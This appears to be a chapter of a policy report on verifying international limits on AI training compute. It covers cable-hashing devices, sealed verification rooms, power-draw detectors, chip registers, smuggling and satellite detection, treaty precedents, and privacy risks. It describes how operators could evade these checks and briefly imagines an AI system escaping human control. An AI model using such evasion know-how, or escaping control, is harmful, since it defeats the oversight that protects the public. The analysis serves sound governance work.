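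MIRI's Naci Cankaya wants to avoid relying on any chip that both sides would have to trust. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), proposes a system that separates recording the work from judging it. If China were checking an American data centre, it would go roughly like this:

1. Simple devices on the cables calculate hashes of everything that enters or leaves a group of machines, and send China only the hashes.
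2. The American operator keeps the data, along with a list of what each part of it was.
3. Some time later, China picks a few of the hashes at random.
4. The operator feeds the matching data into a sealed room at its own site, which contains computers from both countries.
5. Each country's computers check the data against the hashes and run the job again to see whether they get the recorded result.
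6. If the two sets of computers agree, the room releases a short verdict. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

Random sampling can detect violations by checking relatively few jobs. If 1% of recorded jobs break the rule, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in a million does, the same chance requires a sample of about three million. The method therefore suits a limit on large training runs much better than a ban on a single kind of request.

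Re-running a sample shows that the declared job produces the recorded result. It assumes that a second run gives the same answer, which takes special care because AI calculations can differ slightly between machines. It also assumes that the devices see all the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes such devices in detail and aims to make it infeasible to send the results of undeclared work out through the cables. But MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) warns that an operator might smuggle data around the devices.

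A verifier could check a training run in a similar way. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals and record the data used between them, and the verifier would rerun the training between a few of those copies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says these protocols still need research and development.

Inspectors also have to visit the site. Cankaya assumes that they examine randomly chosen parts, while cameras, sensors or guards monitor who enters and which machines they touch. Inspectors can confirm that the cables and machines match the declaration, but they can't see what a chip is calculating or certify that a complicated chip is free of sabotage. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a flaw in a chip's chemistry so well that even an electron microscope would hardly reveal it.

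The electric current a chip draws gives some indication of what it is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and fitted a detector to the pattern of permitted work. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

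That is impressive for a sensor that reads no data. But at the same rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so a verifier would have to combine signals from many chips. The test also used a tiny model and a simulated cheat that did not adapt to the detector. The method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the detector could later miss hidden training without giving any sign that something was wrong.

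### What the two studies of 2025 concluded

In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues asked which agreements states could already verify and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate the work that data centres do | No | Yes |
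| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The conclusion that compliance can be checked in data centres without spying rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues suppose, for example, that algorithms improve quickly and that states use AI for secret military work. They describe two approaches, one using the protected environments that some leading chips already have and the other adding new devices to the network. In both, the operator would reveal its data only inside a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power.

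Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, conclude that states could "eventually" verify rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could ideally do the job alone:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
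- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but their success depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal those accomplices are. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could probably get around the chip features, network devices and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

Both studies list basic unsolved problems. Researchers still need to protect these systems against the most sophisticated attackers and find a way to show that finished hardware contains no hidden back door. Baker and colleagues add that verifying compliance with a rule doesn't show that the rule was the right one, since a model can pass a required test that misses the danger.

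The researcher Miles Brundage contributed to both studies, so they are not fully independent. Neither tested a complete system, and work in 2026 still consists mainly of designs and small experiments. For instance, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of a system that would require several parties to jointly approve a training run. Governments that signed an agreement today would have to rely mostly on inspectors, informants and spies while engineers built the technical checks.

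### Protecting people as well as states

A government that installs privacy-preserving monitors can later change what they look for. Cankaya proposes keeping records detailed enough to identify every calculation a model performs, including what users typed and what the model answered. The sealed room would also run new software on old records, which would help if somebody invented a better test for forbidden training but could also let the government search old conversations for its critics.

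In a treaty between rivals, mutual suspicion protects the data, because each side's computers stop the other's from sending out more than the agreed verdict. But the proposal assumes that each government may be colluding with its own companies, and no one involved represents the users. If both governments wanted to find dissidents, they could approve software that did so. In a domestic system, one government might control both sets of computers.

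Gloria Z, who considers the loss of privacy one of the worst ways AI governance could fail, replies that an auditor can check how a system handles data without seeing the data. For example, an auditor could confirm that every request passes through a safety filter without reading the requests. The same methods might also restrain governments. MIRI lists "domestic mass surveillance" among the uses that network monitoring could rule out. This would improve on ordinary inspections, but only a government that agreed to the monitoring would have to show that it wasn't conducting such surveillance.

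Some safeguards are technical. A device built only to calculate hashes can't start reading messages, and the sealed room could accept only programs that both sides had signed. Baker and colleagues would confine verification to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement the system carries out.

A law could also list the questions the room may be used to answer, set a date for deleting the records, and require a third signature, from a court or privacy regulator, before any new program runs. American law has a precedent for court approval. Under the 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, officials generally need a judge's warrant for an international inspection if the site's owner refuses consent.

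The strongest protection would be never to record conversations. In principle, a verifier could check compliance with a rule about training without such records, by measuring power use, chip counts and total computing. Cankaya expects such coarse measurements to be too weak against a state determined to cheat. Legislators therefore have to choose between a system that a rival could more easily fool and one that their own government could more easily abuse. For domestic rules, the coarser system is probably enough, because a company is a much weaker opponent than a state and has employees who can go to the police.

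No safeguard will stop a government that is willing to ignore the law. But such a government could already demand conversations from AI companies directly. Verification adds to its power mainly by creating records that companies would otherwise have deleted or never kept.

### The country that stays outside

A single country that refused to join an agreement could, in theory, build what everyone else had banned, but it would need advanced chips, which few companies can supply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, that TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all of those chips, and that three companies make the fast memory they need. If the governments responsible for these suppliers cut off a country outside the agreement, most countries could do little about it. China is the main exception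 because it already owns many advanced chips and designs its own, so an agreement without it would have a large gap.

Smugglers get some goods through any blockade. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

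The estimate is wide because so little is known about the trade. Many separate buyers own the chips, but if 140,000 chips as fast as an H100 were in one place, they could perform 10^26 operations in under six weeks, based on Heim and colleagues' figure of 60,000 chips for 90 days.

A register of chips would also have to include those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, but would leave about a million unaccounted for.

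Officials would have to look for the missing chips from outside. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building that size. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe software that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite pictures but missed all four smaller ones. Deliberate concealment would make the search harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site with as many as 100,000 chips.

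Small hidden sites are not yet a serious threat to today's thresholds. A site with 10,000 H100s would need about 18 months to perform 10^26 operations, and one with 1,000 would need almost 15 years. But if the threshold were 10^24, the smaller site could exceed it in under two months.

### Two weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that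 the programme had existed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent organisation whose inspectors visit military and industrial sites. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

Chemical weapons inspectors did much less well with undeclared weapons than with declared ones. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators found that its government used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. The next year, attackers used the nerve agent Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, months after inspectors had confirmed that Russia's declared stockpile was destroyed. Members may demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site in another member state, but none did in the treaty's first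 25 years.

The two treaties differed in more than their use of inspectors. Many armies had come to think chemical weapons had little military value, so they were easier to give up. Stockpiles were also bulky and hard to hide. A frontier data centre is bulky too, but its owner would have far more to gain by cheating. A hidden site with 1,000 chips is more like the secret laboratories that inspectors missed.

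Pasechnik's defection supports Baker and colleagues' view that insiders can expose a violation even when outsiders have no access to the site. But he defected 14 years after the biological weapons treaty came into force, and an AI agreement probably could not survive such a long delay.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far announced much less than a treaty. At a summit in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, in which the White House promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese government promised it "in November".

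*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the dialogue had been set up to prevent misunderstandings and protect both countries. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. In the remarks Sputnik reported, he did not mention inspections or limits on training.

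A government can use a warning channel only for incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026) that each country would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. The United States still has no federal law requiring such reports. If Washington had learned of the Medicare intrusion as late as Australia did, it could not have warned anyone for 84 days.

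Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He still thought talks could build confidence. They could also establish which technical staff to call in an emergency, but neither government would yet be able to check what the other told it.

### How long a threshold lasts

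A fixed compute threshold protects people less as algorithms and data improve, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. If the requirement shrinks by a factor of r each year, the time until it is 100 times smaller is:

years = log 100 ÷ log r

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with about 10^26 operations, which takes 60,000 H100s 90 days. The table shows how long it would take until fewer chips could do the same job in the same time. Satellites start to miss sites with fewer than 10,000 chips. A cluster of 600 chips is one hundredth of the original size. MIRI's proposed treaty would require monitoring of clusters with more than 16 chips.

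| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Until 10,000 chips are enough | Until 600 chips are enough | Until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 years | 4.2 years | 7.5 years |
| 6 times | 1.0 years | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 16 times | 0.6 years | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 60 times | 0.4 years | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which examined the main stage of training in language models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025 and included the later stages of training. It found a rate of 16× or 60× per year, depending on how it combined the results for different levels of ability. Its author expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2× and 200×.

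Sixfold a year is a middle value, though it is lower than the median of about 10 that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found by comparing models directly. Those comparisons ranged from 2 to 400, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. In Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*, the best guess is also 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. A hundredfold fall would take 6.6 years at a rate of 2 and about ten months at a rate of 200.

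The estimates vary so much because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and because developers can train a model to do well on the tests that researchers use to measure ability. Earlier progress in a different field, image recognition, was slower. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the compute needed to match one image-recognition program fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019. That is a fall by a factor of about 1.7 each year, and at that rate a hundredfold fall would take eight and a half years.

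The fastest rates may also be wrong for abilities that no model has yet reached. They describe how quickly developers catch up with an existing model, and one way to catch up is to train a small model on a larger one's answers. Epoch AI describes an early case where a copy kept 97% of the original's abilities using 3% of the compute. If a rule kept anyone from building the larger model, nobody could copy it. Epoch AI also discusses evidence that some algorithmic improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a cap on large runs might slow the discovery or use of better methods.

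However, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect algorithms to improve faster if AI systems take over research on them. They also cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the operations needed to reach a given capability would fall a hundredfold in 4.2 years, and their cost about three hundredfold.

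Legislators can respond by lowering the threshold, as long as somebody notices that the requirement has fallen. They would gain little from waiting until the last column of the table, because at every rate the first sites that satellites might miss become large enough within two years of the ability's first appearance. After that, enforcement depends on tracking the chips and on people who are willing to talk.

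### Released models and scattered training

These calculations apply only to people who have to train a model from scratch. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody else has to train it, and the threshold immediately stops protecting anyone. A verifier would notice the release but couldn't recall the copies by then.

A treaty can still limit further training of a released model. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, MIRI's proposal sets this limit at 10^23 operations, or roughly 60 H100s running for 90 days. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less computation. A rule on releases therefore has to work before publication, when a verifier can still check whether the developer ran the required tests on the model it intends to publish.

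Developers might also avoid large sites by spreading a training run over many small ones. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines in five countries. The run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/1,700 of California's threshold, so it doesn't show that anyone could train a frontier model this way. Harack and colleagues assume that frontier training of this kind will become practical, and conclude that a verifier would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

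Sixty sites with 1,000 chips each could match the original 60,000, and none of them would look unusual from above. The cheat would still have to obtain 60,000 chips, connect the sites and trust the staff at all of them. Scattering a training run therefore hides it from satellites much more easily than from a chip register or a whistleblower programme.

### When ordinary hardware is enough

If a dangerous ability eventually needs only 16 chips, or a few gaming computers, governments could extend monitoring to everyone who owns that much hardware. The methods that protect privacy would then stop working, because guards can watch a few hundred data centres but can't protect a sealed room or a set of cable monitors in every home. Governments could instead require manufacturers to limit what new gaming cards can do, a possibility that Harack and colleagues raise. But older cards would remain in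 use for years, and a limit that officials could change remotely would give them power over tens of millions of private computers. Bostrom's argument for watching everyone would start to apply in this situation.

Governments could also accept that the ability will spread and prepare for it. Companies large enough for officials to monitor would probably develop it first, so defenders would have at least some of the time shown in the table. If a model could find flaws in widely used software, for example, its developer could give the software's makers early access to repair them. A year might be enough for most of them, though many hospitals and factories run old systems that nobody updates.

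Biological threats would need more preparation. Besides watching the companies that make DNA, governments could stockpile protective equipment and build vaccine factories. Much of this would also help against natural pandemics. Epoch AI notes that if algorithms improve fast enough, novices might train a model that helps them make a biological weapon shortly after the first such model appears. At the 60-fold rate, defenders would have two years until 16 chips were enough to train one, and building and testing a new vaccine factory could take most of that time.

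Defence is least promising against a system that could escape human control and outwit the people trying to contain it. Nobody knows what preparation would be enough. Against such a system, a threshold might only allow more time for safety research, and the table shows roughly how much.

From the start, a legislature could require a yearly estimate of how much compute the dangerous ability needs, and fund defences while there were still few monitored sites. It could also require a new vote before officials could monitor anyone with fewer than, say, 1,000 chips. Without such a limit, monitoring could spread by default to small businesses and households, as cash reporting spread to ordinary payments.
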